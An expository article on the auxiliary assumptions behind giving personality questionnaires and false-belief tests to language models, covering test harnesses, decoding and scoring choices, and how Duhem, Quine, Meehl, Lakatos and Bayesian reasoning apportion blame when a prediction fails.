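# Auxiliary assumptions in psychological tests given to language models

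## What is assumed when a language model takes a psychological test

To study attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as extraversion or the ability to reason about other people's beliefs, psychologists ask people standard questions and turn the answers into scores. Since at least 2022, researchers have put the same questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and published scores for the models' personalities, values and reasoning.

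The instructions that come with a psychological questionnaire are written for people. Before a language model can take the questionnaire, someone has to decide what text goes around each question, how the answer options look, how a program turns the model's probabilities into words, and which of those words count as the answer. These decisions make up the *harness*, which is everything between the test item and the score. A theory of extraversion doesn't cover them, so anyone who reads the score as evidence about extraversion relies on extra claims, for instance that it makes no difference whether the options are labeled with letters or numbers. Such a claim is an *auxiliary assumption*. It isn't part of the theory, but the theory can't predict the score without it. As the psychologist Paul Meehl expressed in a formula, a wrong prediction therefore counts against the theory and its auxiliary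 assumptions taken together.

### The vocabulary of testing

The standard definitions come from the American Psychological Association, which publishes the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014) with two partner organisations. A *construct* is the concept or characteristic that a test is designed to measure, such as depression, self-esteem or mathematics achievement. An *item* is a single question, statement or task. A *scale* can be either the set of items that measure one characteristic or the system of numbers that expresses a value, and the *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education lists both meanings.

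Both meanings apply to the *Big Five Inventory (BFI)*, a common personality questionnaire, here in the version of John and Srivastava (1999). Its 44 short phrases complete the stem "I see myself as someone who", and the respondent rates each from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Eight phrases form the extraversion scale. The rest cover agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness, the other "Big Five" dimensions.

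*Reliability* is the consistency of scores when the testing procedure is repeated. In classical test theory, an observed score is the sum of a true score and a random error, $X = T + E$, where the true score is the average a person would get over infinitely many repetitions. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. What counts as a repetition depends on the construct. The APA *Standards* treat scores from two successive days as repetitions if the test measures a trait, but not if it measures mood or hunger, which can change overnight. They add that for some personality measures, substantially changing the wording creates a different form of the test.

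*Validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. Because validity belongs to the interpretation, the APA *Standards* reject the phrase "the validity of the test." An interpretation rests on several propositions, each of which needs its own support. If a school uses a mathematics test to place students in an advanced course, one such proposition is that writing ability does not unduly influence the scores. Psychometricians call the effect of irrelevant factors on scores *construct-irrelevant variance*.

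A test can be highly reliable and still support no valid interpretation. A wrong answer key, for example, distorts every administration in the same way, so the scores are consistent but wrong. A fault in a test harness can have the same effect.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model takes in a text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a raw number $z_i$, and a formula turns these numbers into probabilities for the next token:

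$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the *temperature*. Low values concentrate the probability on the most likely tokens, and high values spread it out. A program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

A model's immediate response to a questionnaire item is a probability distribution, and somebody applies a rule to turn it into the number in the data file. Suppose the probabilities of the ratings 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.20. A program that always takes the most probable rating records a 4. One that draws at random from the distribution records a 4 in about 40% of runs and a 1 in about 5%. One that takes the probability-weighted average records 3.6. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) makes the same point about tests of reasoning, where the distribution is the same whether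 the researcher samples text from it or compares the probabilities of a fixed set of answers.

### One item on its way to a score

Item 1 of the BFI is "is talkative". Its route to a verdict on the model begins with the question of who is answering. Developers can place a *system prompt*, a block of standing instructions, ahead of a conversation, and a *chat template* adds the markers that separate this block from the user's messages and the model's replies. Researchers fill the slots very differently:

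- A neutral template in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) opens with "You are completing a psychometric questionnaire", arrives as an ordinary user message and leaves open who "you" is.
- In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) the system message asks the model to role-play a specific person and supplies that person's answers to 20 personality items.
- A template in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) requests answers "as the current AI model" and allows N/A where an item has no stable AI analogue.

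Whichever text they choose, researchers assume that it identifies the respondent they have in mind and that the "you" in the questionnaire refers to that respondent. They also assume that it does not matter whether the text is in the system prompt or the user's message.

Researchers also make assumptions about the task instruction. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) assembled five versions modelled on earlier studies. One describes the task as a psychological evaluation, demands a rating with no other text, and adds "If unsure, make your best guess. Don't overthink it." Another asks for a response that matches "your description". A researcher who uses only one version assumes that its wording explains the procedure without affecting the answer, so that any of the others would have worked as well. Demanding a best guess also assumes that a forced rating expresses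 the same attribute as an answer the model would give freely.

The item can be worded in several ways. Besides "is talkative", Schwager and colleagues use "has a lot to say", "has a tendency to talk extensively", "often talks a great deal" and "is often chatting". The assumption that these are interchangeable is hard to reconcile with the rule in the *Standards* about changes of wording. A deeper assumption is that the phrase means the same thing for a model as for a person. Someone who rates herself as talkative can think back over dinners and meetings. A chatbot writes when a user writes to it, and it isn't clear whether its talkativeness would be the length of its replies or something else, or whether the word applies at all.

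Even when the phrase stays the same, the template around it can change the question. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, reproduce three templates from earlier studies. In one, the item is a statement about "you", and the model is asked how accurate it is. In another, the item describes someone else, and the model is asked how much that person is like "you". In the third, the model is asked only for a score from 1 to 5.

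The options then need symbols and an order. Schwager and colleagues use the sets 1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e and x1–x5. The assumption is that "A" and "1" are interchangeable names for a position between disagreement and agreement, and that the model connects each name to the right verbal label. People respond to the words beside the symbol. But to a model, "A" and "1" are different tokens that appeared in different contexts in its training text, so either may be more probable for reasons unrelated to the trait being measured. The order of the options may also affect the answer. On the BFI form, 5 means strong agreement, but in one of the templates that Gupta and colleagues reproduce, 1 means agree and 5 means disagree. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) uses two versions of each questionnaire, one with the options running from high to low and the other from low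 to high.

*Decoding settings* are the rules for producing text from the probabilities. Gupta and colleagues set the temperature to 0.01, which practically guarantees the most probable answer. They reason that taking the most frequent of five or ten sampled answers would converge on the same result. It does with many samples, but with five draws from the invented distribution above, a rating other than 4 is the most frequent a little over a third of the time. Using such a low temperature assumes that the most probable answer is the model's answer, even when another is almost as probable.

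The usual reliability statistics require many respondents, so other researchers have one model play many personas, or draw many answers from it, and count each sampled answer as one respondent. Gupta and colleagues object that this resembles asking one person to pose as a crowd and then declaring the test reliable for the crowd. Decoding settings also include a length limit and, in many current models, a reasoning mode in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Schwager and colleagues switched that mode off, which is necessary if the rating is to be the first thing the model produces.

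*Answer extraction* turns the output into something a program can score. One rule accepts only exact phrases such as "Somewhat like me" and discards everything else as invalid. With a *first-token readout*, researchers generate no text. They look up the probabilities of the option symbols at the position where the answer would begin and rescale them to add up to one. If a symbol spans several tokens, as "x1" may, they multiply the probabilities of its tokens. This method assumes that the most probable symbol matches what the model would have written in full, and that the probability on all other tokens can be ignored. If 30 per cent of the probability is on words that would begin a refusal, the rescaled probabilities will not show that the model might have refused.

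Scoring comes last. Three of the eight extraversion items point the other way: "is reserved", "tends to be quiet" and "is sometimes shy, inhibited". The scoring key reverses them by subtracting the rating from 6, so that the scale score is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{8}\left[x_1 + (6-x_6) + x_{11} + x_{16} + (6-x_{21}) + x_{26} + (6-x_{31}) + x_{36}\right]$$

Reverse-keying assumes that rejecting "quiet" amounts to accepting "talkative". It also reduces the effect of a habit of agreeing with everything, but doesn't remove it here, because five items are keyed toward extraversion and only three toward introversion. If the options run from disagree to agree, a model that always outputs the first one rates every item 1 and scores 2.5. If the order is reversed, it rates every item 5 and scores 3.5. The midpoint is 3, so the same habit looks like mild introversion in one layout and mild extraversion in the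 other.

Averaging the eight items assumes that they measure the same trait. There is evidence for this in people. A guide to Big Five measures from the University of Oregon explains that talkativeness and assertiveness share a factor because people who have one usually have the other. This evidence concerns differences among people, and it doesn't establish whether anything similar holds among models or among the personas of one model.

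From an extraversion score of, say, 4.1, a researcher may conclude that "the model is extraverted". "Extraverted" is a comparative term, so the conclusion relies on human norms, the distribution of scores in some reference population. It also assumes that the ratings carry over to situations outside the questionnaire. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticises personality tests of models on this ground, arguing that "what would you do" questions have little connection to situations with real consequences. Finally, the score was obtained from the model in one harness, so attributing it to the model alone assumes that another reasonable harness would have given about the same score.

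### What carries over from human testing

Researchers who test people make many of the same assumptions, including that respondents understand the items and do not merely present themselves in a good light, that items on one scale measure the same thing, and that answers to a questionnaire are informative about behavior elsewhere. They also worry about option order, although the two papers on models describe the human evidence differently. Gupta and colleagues cite studies in which reversing the options left human personality scores unchanged, while Schwager and colleagues cite work on survey questions as evidence of response-order bias in people. Both may be right, since opinion surveys and personality inventories are different instruments.

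Test theory requires that taking a test once does not affect the results of taking it again. This is easier to satisfy with a language model than with people, who remember questions. A model that starts each time from a fresh conversation has no memory of earlier attempts, and a researcher can repeat the test thousands of times. But repeating it reveals little if the settings suppress variation. At a temperature close to zero, the same prompt gives practically the same answer every time, so near-perfect consistency reflects the decoding rule.

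Schwager and colleagues observe that the prompt is the measuring instrument and also, together with the model's weights, the respondent. A questionnaire's wording may sway a person's answers, but she existed before it and brings her own history to it. A model's weights also persist between tests, but the character that answers takes shape from the prompt, including the instruction, the option list and the persona description. The model receives no boundary between the words that define who is answering and the words that ask the question. If a new instruction shifts the score, the instrument, the respondent or both may have changed, and a single pair of scores cannot show which. The assumptions about what "you" refers to, whether option symbols are equivalent and whether a sampled answer can be treated as a respondent therefore have no close counterpart in tests given to people.

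### Capacity constructs and trait constructs

Extraversion is a *trait construct*, which concerns what a model tends to do across situations. A *capacity construct* concerns what the model can do, and the standard example is the ability to track another person's false belief. In a typical test, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, someone else moves it, and the model has to say where the character will look for it.

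As Klehe and Latham (2008) recount in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, Lee Cronbach distinguished tests of maximum performance, in which examiners encourage candidates to earn the best score they can, from tests of typical performance, which investigate "not what the person can do but what he does". His example of typical performance was an employee's courtesy on days when she is not on her best behaviour.

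When a test measures a capacity, the central assumption is that the model had a fair chance to show it. Hu and Frank use the term *task demands* for difficulties unrelated to the capacity under test. For example, putting a sum in a story about shopping adds task demands, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a child who fails a false-belief test because she does not understand the wording of the question. It draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion. The same passage adds that a single success does not establish a capacity.

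Capacity tests have right answers, so a researcher can try several templates and see whether accuracy rises. This check isn't possible with trait questionnaires because, as Gupta and colleagues point out, nobody knows the correct rating for a model on "is talkative". Researchers therefore can't tell from the ratings whether one template is more correct than another. They also can't look for the template that produces the best performance, since more extraversion is not a better result.

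To rate itself on a trait test, a respondent must also be able to understand each statement, arrive at an answer and place that answer on the scale. Gupta and colleagues note that a model can go wrong at any of these steps. A model that fails at all of them still gets an extraversion score. If its ratings are evenly random, that score will be near 3, the same as a moderately extraverted respondent's.

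## The logic of a failed prediction in Duhem, Quine, Lakatos and Meehl

Suppose a researcher's theory implies that a chatbot is strongly extraverted, but the questionnaire gives it a score of 3. The theory may be wrong, or the chatbot may have answered at random. She can't tell which from the score alone.

The simplest account of refutation ignores auxiliary assumptions. A theory implies an observation, the observation doesn't occur, and so the theory is false. Logicians call this form of argument *modus tollens*, and the philosopher Karl Popper made it central to his account of science. One of his examples was the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers checked whether the sun's gravity bends starlight as Einstein had predicted. Popper wrote that if the effect had been definitely absent, the theory would have been "simply refuted" (quoted in the blog post *Heads I win, tails you lose?*). But to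 conclude that the effect was absent, the astronomers would have had to trust their telescopes and their measurements of very small shifts on photographic plates.

### Duhem's claim and Quine's wider one

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that no experiment in physics can refute a hypothesis in isolation. To derive a prediction from a hypothesis, a physicist has to assume others, including some about how her instruments work. If the prediction fails, she learns only that at least one of these hypotheses is wrong.

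Duhem thought that an opinion could be unreasonable even if it contradicted nothing, and so that a scientist whose prediction fails may not blame whichever assumption she likes. Laudan (1990), in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, takes as his motto Duhem's remark that "pure logic is not the only rule for our judgments".

In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine made a wider claim, which covered all knowledge. He held that a person can keep any theory despite any evidence by changing something else. For example, someone who says there are brick houses on Elm Street and then finds none can keep the statement by deciding that "Elm Street" now means Oak Street, which has some. She can also decide that she hallucinated, or revise the laws of logic. Philosophers have taken most seriously the option of revising an auxiliary theory. They use the name *Duhem–Quine thesis* for the view that predictions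 come from groups of theories and never from one theory alone.

Laudan accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that a theory on its own makes no testable predictions. He disputes the further claim that any theory can be "reconciled" with any evidence. "Reconciled" has two meanings. It may mean only that the theory no longer contradicts the evidence, which is always possible because one can drop the assumption that connected the theory to the failed prediction. But that assumption usually supported other conclusions too, and they lose its support. The researcher with the chatbot could drop the assumption that the questionnaire measures extraversion in chatbots. The score of 3 would then no longer contradict her theory, but she also could not count as evidence any earlier scores from that questionnaire that seemed to confirm it.

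In the more demanding sense, reconciling a theory with the evidence means finding a replacement assumption that, together with the theory, implies the observed result. Laudan points out that nobody has proved that a non-trivial replacement always exists, and that Quine conceded this for a time around 1962. Even if one exists, keeping the theory isn't necessarily rational. A theory can imply a result without explaining it or gaining support from it, for instance if someone built the theory from that result. Laudan argues that if consistency with the evidence were enough, the flat-earth hypothesis would be as sound as the standard one.

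Duhem's point about logic survives this criticism, and so does the practical problem of deciding which member of the group to blame.

### Meehl's formula

Meehl, who worked at the University of Minnesota, wrote out what has to be in the group when the theory is psychological. The formula in Meehl's *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990) is

$$(T \cdot A_t \cdot A_i \cdot C_p \cdot C_n) \rightarrow (O_1 \supset O_2)$$

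The dots mean "and", and the arrow means that the right side follows deductively from the left. The horseshoe is a weaker "if … then", which excludes only the case where $O_1$ occurs and $O_2$ does not. The right side has two observations because, as Meehl explains in a companion paper, *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990), a theory and a statement of conditions together imply relations between facts, not single facts. Meehl (2003) still used the formula, with slightly different letters, in a handout for a talk.

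In an invented story for a false-belief test, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and goes out, and Ben moves them to a shelf. The model has to say where Anna will look first, choosing A, the drawer, or B, the shelf.

| Letter | Meehl's meaning | In the false-belief test |
|---|---|---|
| $T$ | The theory of interest | The model can track what another person falsely believes. |
| $A_t$ | Theoretical auxiliaries: supplementary theories about the subject matter | People look for things where they believe them to be. A system that tracks Anna's belief will use it to predict where she looks. |
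| $A_i$ | Instrumental auxiliaries: assumptions about the means of control and measurement | The model can follow the template. "A" and "B" work as names for the drawer and the shelf. The decoding settings don't distort the answer. The extraction rule reads the answer correctly. |
| $C_p$ | Ceteris paribus clause: other things are equal | Nothing else pushes the model systematically toward "shelf", such as a habit of repeating the last place in the story. |
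| $C_n$ | The experimental conditions | The researcher sent this story to this model with the settings she reports. |
| $O_1$ | The first observation | The model receives the story and the question. |
| $O_2$ | The second observation | The program records A, the drawer. |

Now suppose that the program records B. The refutation is a valid argument:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&(T \cdot A_t \cdot A_i \cdot C_p \cdot C_n) \rightarrow (O_1 \supset O_2)\\
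&O_1 \cdot \sim O_2\\
&\therefore\ \sim(T \cdot A_t \cdot A_i \cdot C_p \cdot C_n)
\end{aligned}
$$

The tilde means "not". The conclusion denies the whole conjunction, which is logically the same as

$$\sim T \ \vee\ \sim A_t \ \vee\ \sim A_i \ \vee\ \sim C_p \ \vee\ \sim C_n$$

where the wedge means "or", possibly more than one. The researcher wanted to find out about $T$. She has found out that at least one of five things is false, and one of the five, $A_i$, is itself a bundle of four claims about the harness.

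A trait theory usually needs more auxiliary assumptions. Suppose the theory is that extraversion is a stable trait of the model. Then $O_1$ might be a high extraversion score on a questionnaire, and $O_2$ a tendency to fill a user's holiday itinerary with parties and group tours. Both observations depend on a prompt and a scoring rule, so $A_i$ has to cover two instruments. $A_t$ has to include the claim that an extraverted assistant would show its extraversion when planning for somebody else, which isn't obvious even for human travel agents.

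Some claims could go under more than one letter. For example, a prompt is part of both the instrument and the respondent, so a claim about a system prompt that begins "You are a cheerful assistant" could go under $A_i$ or $T$.

### Loose derivations and doubtful auxiliaries

In the companion paper, Meehl uses the formula to explain why he read a fair and thorough review of the research on a friend's theory and still couldn't tell whether the theory was well supported. He lists ten obfuscating factors and says about half make good theories look bad, while the others tend to make poor theories look good. He limits this criticism to "soft" areas such as personality and social psychology, and to studies whose theories predict only that two things are related or that one group will outscore another.

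The first factor is a *loose derivation chain*. The arrow in the formula stands for a deduction, but in most of psychology the theorist gets from theory to prediction through steps that seem too obvious to state. Meehl says the unstated step is sometimes just reliance on the ordinary meaning of a trait name. The holiday example has this fault. The word "extraverted" suggests parties, so the prediction sounds right, although nobody has derived it from a theory of how language models work. A failed prediction counts less as a strict refutation when the chain is looser.

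The second factor is *problematic auxiliary theories*. The researcher has stated her extra premises, but each may be almost as doubtful as the theory under test. Meehl illustrates this with an experiment on whether introverts and extraverts differ in their need for company under stress. The experimenter falsely tells some students that they got an F on an exam. He then gives them the Thematic Apperception Test, in which they tell stories about pictures, and scores the stories for signs of wanting company. The experiment works only if the bad news makes students anxious and the stories reveal their need for company. Meehl considers these assumptions arguably as problematic as the theory itself.

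In the same experiment, a straight-A student may not believe the grade, or may be furious with whoever marked the exam, and his anger may change his stories. A weak student may hardly care. The ceteris paribus clause allows students to differ, because ordinary variation between them ends up in the statistical error, but it requires that no unlisted factor work systematically against the predicted effect in some part of the sample. A habit of choosing the last option would be such a factor in a test of a language model.

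Meehl also worries about the conditions, $C_n$. A research assistant who likes the theory may unintentionally slant how she delivers the news. A script that sends prompts to a model avoids this bias, but a mistake in it affects every item in the same way and so doesn't average out.

Doubts about several premises add up faster than one might expect. If a prediction needs five independent auxiliaries and each is 90 per cent likely to be true, the probability that all five are true is

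$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

Even if the theory is certainly true, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one other premise is false. The prediction may then still be correct by luck, but the theory no longer guarantees it. If each auxiliary is 80 per cent likely, the chance that they are all true falls from 59 to 33 per cent. The false-belief table lists about eight auxiliaries, and if each is 90 per cent likely, the chance that they are all true is 43 per cent.

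These figures assume that the five assumptions fail independently. The joint probability could be as high as 0.9 if one clumsy template would make them all fail together, and it would be 0.5 if no two could fail at once. A researcher can raise some of the individual probabilities by checking, for example by reading the log to see whether the prompt was sent as intended. It is much harder to check whether "talkative" means anything definite when the respondent is a chatbot. Bayesian philosophers have a method for dividing the remaining blame for a failed prediction.

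### The hard core and the protective belt

Imre Lakatos thought scientists were right not to drop a theory at its first failed prediction. He held that research programmes "grow in a permanent ocean of anomalies", so scientists who gave up a theory after every anomaly would have none left. He distinguished a programme's *hard core*, the claims its supporters will not give up, from a *protective belt* of assumptions they are willing to change. When a prediction fails, they conclude that an assumption in the belt is false.

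*Appraising and Amending Theories* puts nearly everything else in the formula into the belt: the peripheral parts of $T$, both kinds of auxiliary, the ceteris paribus clause, the conditions and even the observations, since a researcher can reject a report that the prediction failed. Meehl calls the strategy a *Lakatosian defence*.

Supporters can go on defending a theory against failed predictions forever, so Lakatos judged a series of theories over time instead of one theory at a time. Rubin (2025) explains this with swans in *The Replication Crisis is Less of a “Crisis” in Lakatos’ Philosophy*. Someone who believes that being a swan causes whiteness learns of black swans in Australia, and adds that in Australia being a swan causes blackness. If the addition only restates the sightings, it explains nothing. If it leads to a new prediction, such as a genetic difference between Australian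 swans and others, and the prediction succeeds, the research programme is *progressive*. If supporters keep adding exceptions to accommodate old failures and their new predictions don't come true, it is *degenerating*. Lakatos considered a theory falsified only once a successor had accounted for the evidence supporting the old theory and made new predictions that were improbable under it, some of which succeeded.

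Meehl wanted to be able to judge, before the history of a research programme is complete, whether defending its theory is rational. His first condition is that the theory must have "money in the bank", a record of predicting things that would have been very unlikely if the theory were false. He calls such successes "damn strange coincidences" and illustrates them with the weather. If a theory correctly predicts that it will rain some time next April, it gains almost no support. If it correctly names the five rainy days, it gains a good deal, and if it also gives the rainfall for each day, it gains much more.

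Meehl even proposed a rough index of how much a theory earns from one test. Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, gives it as

$$C_i = \left(1 - \frac{\text{deviation}}{S}\right)\left(1 - \frac{\text{tolerance}}{S}\right)$$

$S$ is the *Spielraum*, the range of values that were plausible beforehand. The tolerance is the width of the interval that the theory allows, and the deviation is the distance from the edge of that interval to the result.

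On an extraversion scale from 1 to 5, $S$ is 4. Suppose one theory predicts only that the model will score above 3, and the model scores 4.5. The deviation is 0 and the tolerance is 2, so the index is $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. Another theory predicts a score between 4.0 and 4.4, which is off by 0.1. Its index is $0.975 \times 0.9 \approx 0.88$. The second theory failed its test but has the higher index because its prediction was riskier and almost right. The index does not account for doubts about the auxiliaries. It would still be 0.88 if the model's score reflected only option order.

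The second condition is that the repair must not be *ad hoc*. It should yield new predictions that pass, and it should draw on ideas already in the theory rather than on something unrelated. In the false-belief example, a defender might say that the letters A and B confused the model. If so, the model will answer correctly on new stories when it can write "the drawer" instead of choosing a letter. The letters will also cause mistakes on questions that don't involve beliefs, such as where the keys are now. The repair is only an excuse unless the defender tests these predictions. If both come true, she has learned something about the model.

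Meehl similarly warns against gerrymandering the auxiliaries. Someone who blames the letters for one failure has to explain why they did not interfere with the tests the model passed. He offers these principles as "friendly advice" and says nobody has clear-cut rules for deciding which part of the protective belt to change first.

### Can researchers set the ceteris paribus clause aside?

An apparently easier way to make a failure count against the theory is for researchers to agree, before the test, to treat the ceteris paribus clause as provisionally true. If they also accept every other premise except $T$, the failure implies by modus tollens that $T$ is false. Lakatos discussed this approach as *naive methodological falsificationism*, and Rubin gives three reasons for rejecting it.

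Turning a theory's proviso into a separate claim changes what is being tested. "Being a swan causes whiteness, provided that no other relevant factor is at work" becomes "being a swan causes whiteness, *and* no other relevant factor is at work". The second statement is easy to refute but unrealistic, since nobody believes that nothing else could affect a swan's color.

The approach also doesn't match how scientists behave. A researcher who accepts the clause that no other factor matters may spend the next year investigating other factors, as her colleagues are already doing. Rubin quotes Meehl's remark that the clause could be literally acceptable only if every other domain of psychology had been thoroughly researched.

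His last objection is that the refutation has no use. Even defenders of the approach agree that a logically refuted theory need not be abandoned, and that the clause is open to question again after the test. They could have left it open to question all along and looked for the best explanation of the result.

If, as Rubin argues, a failure never refutes a causal theory, its supporters may "temporarily" ignore failures for a long time, and he accepts that Lakatosians feel free to do so. The judgment that a programme has degenerated is supposed to limit this, but Lakatos gave no deadline by which a programme must make up for its failures. Still, Rubin doesn't ask researchers to doubt everything at once, and he notes that Lakatos and Popper both thought it unavoidable to accept some initial conditions and auxiliary hypotheses provisionally. A researcher who has checked the answer key may take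 its correctness for granted, but she should not assume that nothing besides belief tracking affects the model's answers.

Lakatos also suggested severely testing the ceteris paribus clause, the assumption that no other factor is interfering. A researcher names a specific factor that might matter, tests whether it does, and repeats this with other factors. If many of them turn out to be harmless, the clause becomes more credible. Such tests are easy to run on a language model, because the researcher can rerun the same story with the options reversed as often as she likes. But the list of possible factors is endless, and a model may be sensitive to some that no psychologist would think of listing.

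### Psychology's theory crisis

In the 2010s, researchers who repeated well-known psychological experiments often failed to get the original results. One team attempted 100 replications and rated only 39 per cent of the effects as replicated. Most of the proposed remedies concerned statistics and reporting. Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2019), in *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology*, argue that a weak logical link between theories and their tests is also to blame. Many psychological theories imply a hypothesis only when combined with many auxiliary assumptions that nobody has evaluated. Their argument applies Meehl's point about loose derivation chains to the whole discipline.

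They distinguish two kinds of research that look alike in print. In theory-testing research, the theory strongly implies the hypothesis, so a failed prediction is evidence against the theory. In discovery-oriented research, the theory only indicates where to look for effects that would support it. Failing to find an effect doesn't count against the theory, and searching for many effects carries a high risk of false positives.

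Much work with language models is discovery-oriented in this sense. Someone who tries twenty prompts to find one that elicits a capacity learns little from each failure. By the same reasoning, she should be cautious about the one success until she has repeated it on new items.

Oberauer and Lewandowsky recommend stating theories as computational models, so that the predictions follow by calculation. *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*, by Robinson, Williams and colleagues, examines a dispute about visual working memory in which researchers had already done this. In the usual task, a participant sees several colored squares and, after a short delay, judges whether the square at one location is the same as before. *Slot* theories hold that people store about three or four items and forget the others completely, while *continuous resource* theories hold that people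 keep some information about every item, however noisy.

Researchers vary how often a change occurs and plot the rate of correct "different" answers against the rate of false ones. The theory that memory has all-or-none slots predicts a straight line, while the theory that memories are noisy predicts a bent one. An influential 2008 study and a later replication and extension both reported support for slots.

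Robinson and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that experiments with only three change rates can produce points in a region where a line and a curve fit about equally well. The competing models also made different or unchecked assumptions about matters unrelated to storage, such as whether a participant's readiness to answer "different" changes as the number of squares grows. When Robinson and colleagues gave the models the same assumptions, the models fitted equally well in all but one experiment. The resource models did better in that experiment, which had more change rates.

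The original conclusions therefore still depended on the auxiliaries, even though the model was mathematical. But because every assumption was an explicit part of the model, someone else could change one, refit the model and correct the conclusions. The claim that a chatbot is extraverted has no such model behind it, so a critic who suspects a hidden assumption has to guess what it is.

### What constructs in language models have in the bank

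Psychologists have used extraversion and false-belief understanding to make predictions about people. Saying that a language model is extraverted adds the claim that the construct applies to this kind of system, and that claim needs its own evidence.

Some predictions about model traits are so safe that their success provides little evidence for the trait. If a researcher writes "you are outgoing and talkative" in the system prompt, the extraversion score will probably rise. A model that merely stayed consistent with its prompt would produce the same rise, since the questionnaire asks in nearly the same words. She would get stronger evidence by using a questionnaire score to predict, within a narrow interval, how often the model would propose group activities to users who had never mentioned them, because that prediction would be much less likely to succeed by coincidence. A series of such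 successes would give her a reason to keep the trait claim when a later prediction failed. Until then, a defender who blames the test harness for an unwelcome trait score has little evidence for the claim.

Capacity claims can gain support faster because their test items have right answers. A model that guesses on twenty new two-option stories will get all of them right about once in a million attempts. But under Meehl's principle, the support depends on how probable the success would be if the theory were false, and guessing is only one alternative. Stories about moved objects are standard in psychology, so a model's training text may have included many of them, and the model may have learned that the right answer is usually the first hiding place. A model that had learned this would probably answer twenty similar stories correctly even without the capacity being tested.

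A failed test doesn't refute a theory just because the theory has a weak record of successful predictions. Whatever the record, Meehl's logic shows only that the theory or one of the other assumptions behind the prediction is false. If nobody has checked the auxiliary assumptions, the researcher may have to leave the matter open. The same holds for the theory that language models cannot track beliefs, which predicts that they will fail the test. When a model passes, supporters of the theory can defend it by saying that the story was in the model's training data. They then have to make a new prediction too, that the model will fail when someone rewrites the story so that the familiar answer is wrong.

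## Dividing the blame by probability

In Meehl's formula, a failed prediction shows only that at least one premise is false. But a researcher usually trusts some premises more than others. She may have checked her answer-extraction rule against hundreds of replies but only assumed that the model understands what the letters A and B stand for. Bayesian philosophers express confidence in each premise as a probability and calculate how much to lower each one when the prediction fails.

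They rely on Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let $T$ be the theory and $F$ the failed prediction. The *prior*, $P(T)$, is the probability of the theory before the test. The *posterior*, $P(T \mid F)$, is its probability given the failure. The *likelihood*, $P(F \mid T)$, is the probability of the failure if the theory is true. The theorem connects them:

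$$P(T \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(F \mid T)\,P(T) + P(F \mid \sim T)\,P(\sim T)}$$

The auxiliary assumption $A$ comes in through the likelihood, because a true theory can yield a false prediction when something is wrong with the harness:

$$P(F \mid T) = P(F \mid T, A)\,P(A) + P(F \mid T, \sim A)\,P(\sim A)$$

This second formula assumes that $T$ and $A$ are independent, so learning that the harness works would not by itself change anyone's confidence in the theory.

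### A failed false-belief test in numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any experiment. A model takes a set of stories like the one about Anna's keys. $T$ is the theory that it can track false beliefs, $A$ is the claim that the harness works, and $F$ is a score below the pass mark. Before the test, the researcher holds that:

- The theory has a probability of 0.6.
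- A model that has the capacity fails with probability 0.05 if the harness works.
- A model that has the capacity fails with probability 0.8 if the harness is faulty.
- A model that lacks the capacity fails with probability 0.9, whatever the state of the harness. The other 0.1 allows for a shortcut that happens to give the right answers.

Suppose she is fairly confident in the harness, with $P(A) = 0.7$. If the theory is true, the probability of failure is

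$$P(F \mid T) = 0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.275$$

and after the failure the theory has the probability

$$P(T \mid F) = \frac{0.275 \times 0.6}{0.275 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.165}{0.525} \approx 0.31$$

For the harness, she adds up the two ways in which the model could have failed while the harness worked:

$$P(A \mid F) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.7 \times 0.9}{0.525} = \frac{0.273}{0.525} = 0.52$$

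The failure makes it less likely both that the model has the capacity and that the harness worked. The most probable explanation, at 48 per cent, is that the harness worked and the model lacks the capacity. There is a 27 per cent chance that the model has the capacity but the harness was faulty, and a 21 per cent chance that the model lacks the capacity and the harness was also faulty. The remaining 4 per cent is the chance that the model has the capacity, the harness worked, and the model failed by fluke.

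Changing only her initial confidence in the harness gives very different results:

| $P(A)$ before the test | $P(T)$ after the failure | $P(A)$ after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

The model, the stories and the answers are the same in all three rows. If she has good reason to trust the harness, the failure nearly refutes the theory. If she mostly doubts the harness, the theory's probability falls only from 0.6 to 0.49, and she learns more about her harness than about the model. So the checks she makes before the test largely determine how much she can learn about the construct from a failure.

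Bayes' theorem would give the same answer if she made the same checks afterward. But people who wait tend to look for faults only when they dislike a result. In particle physics, much of the checking comes first. Mättig and Stöltzner (2018), in *Model Choice and Crucial Tests*, argue that the search for the Higgs boson built on earlier precision experiments and the strategies those experiments had established. They think this background kept Duhem's problem under control when physicists announced the discovery in 2012.

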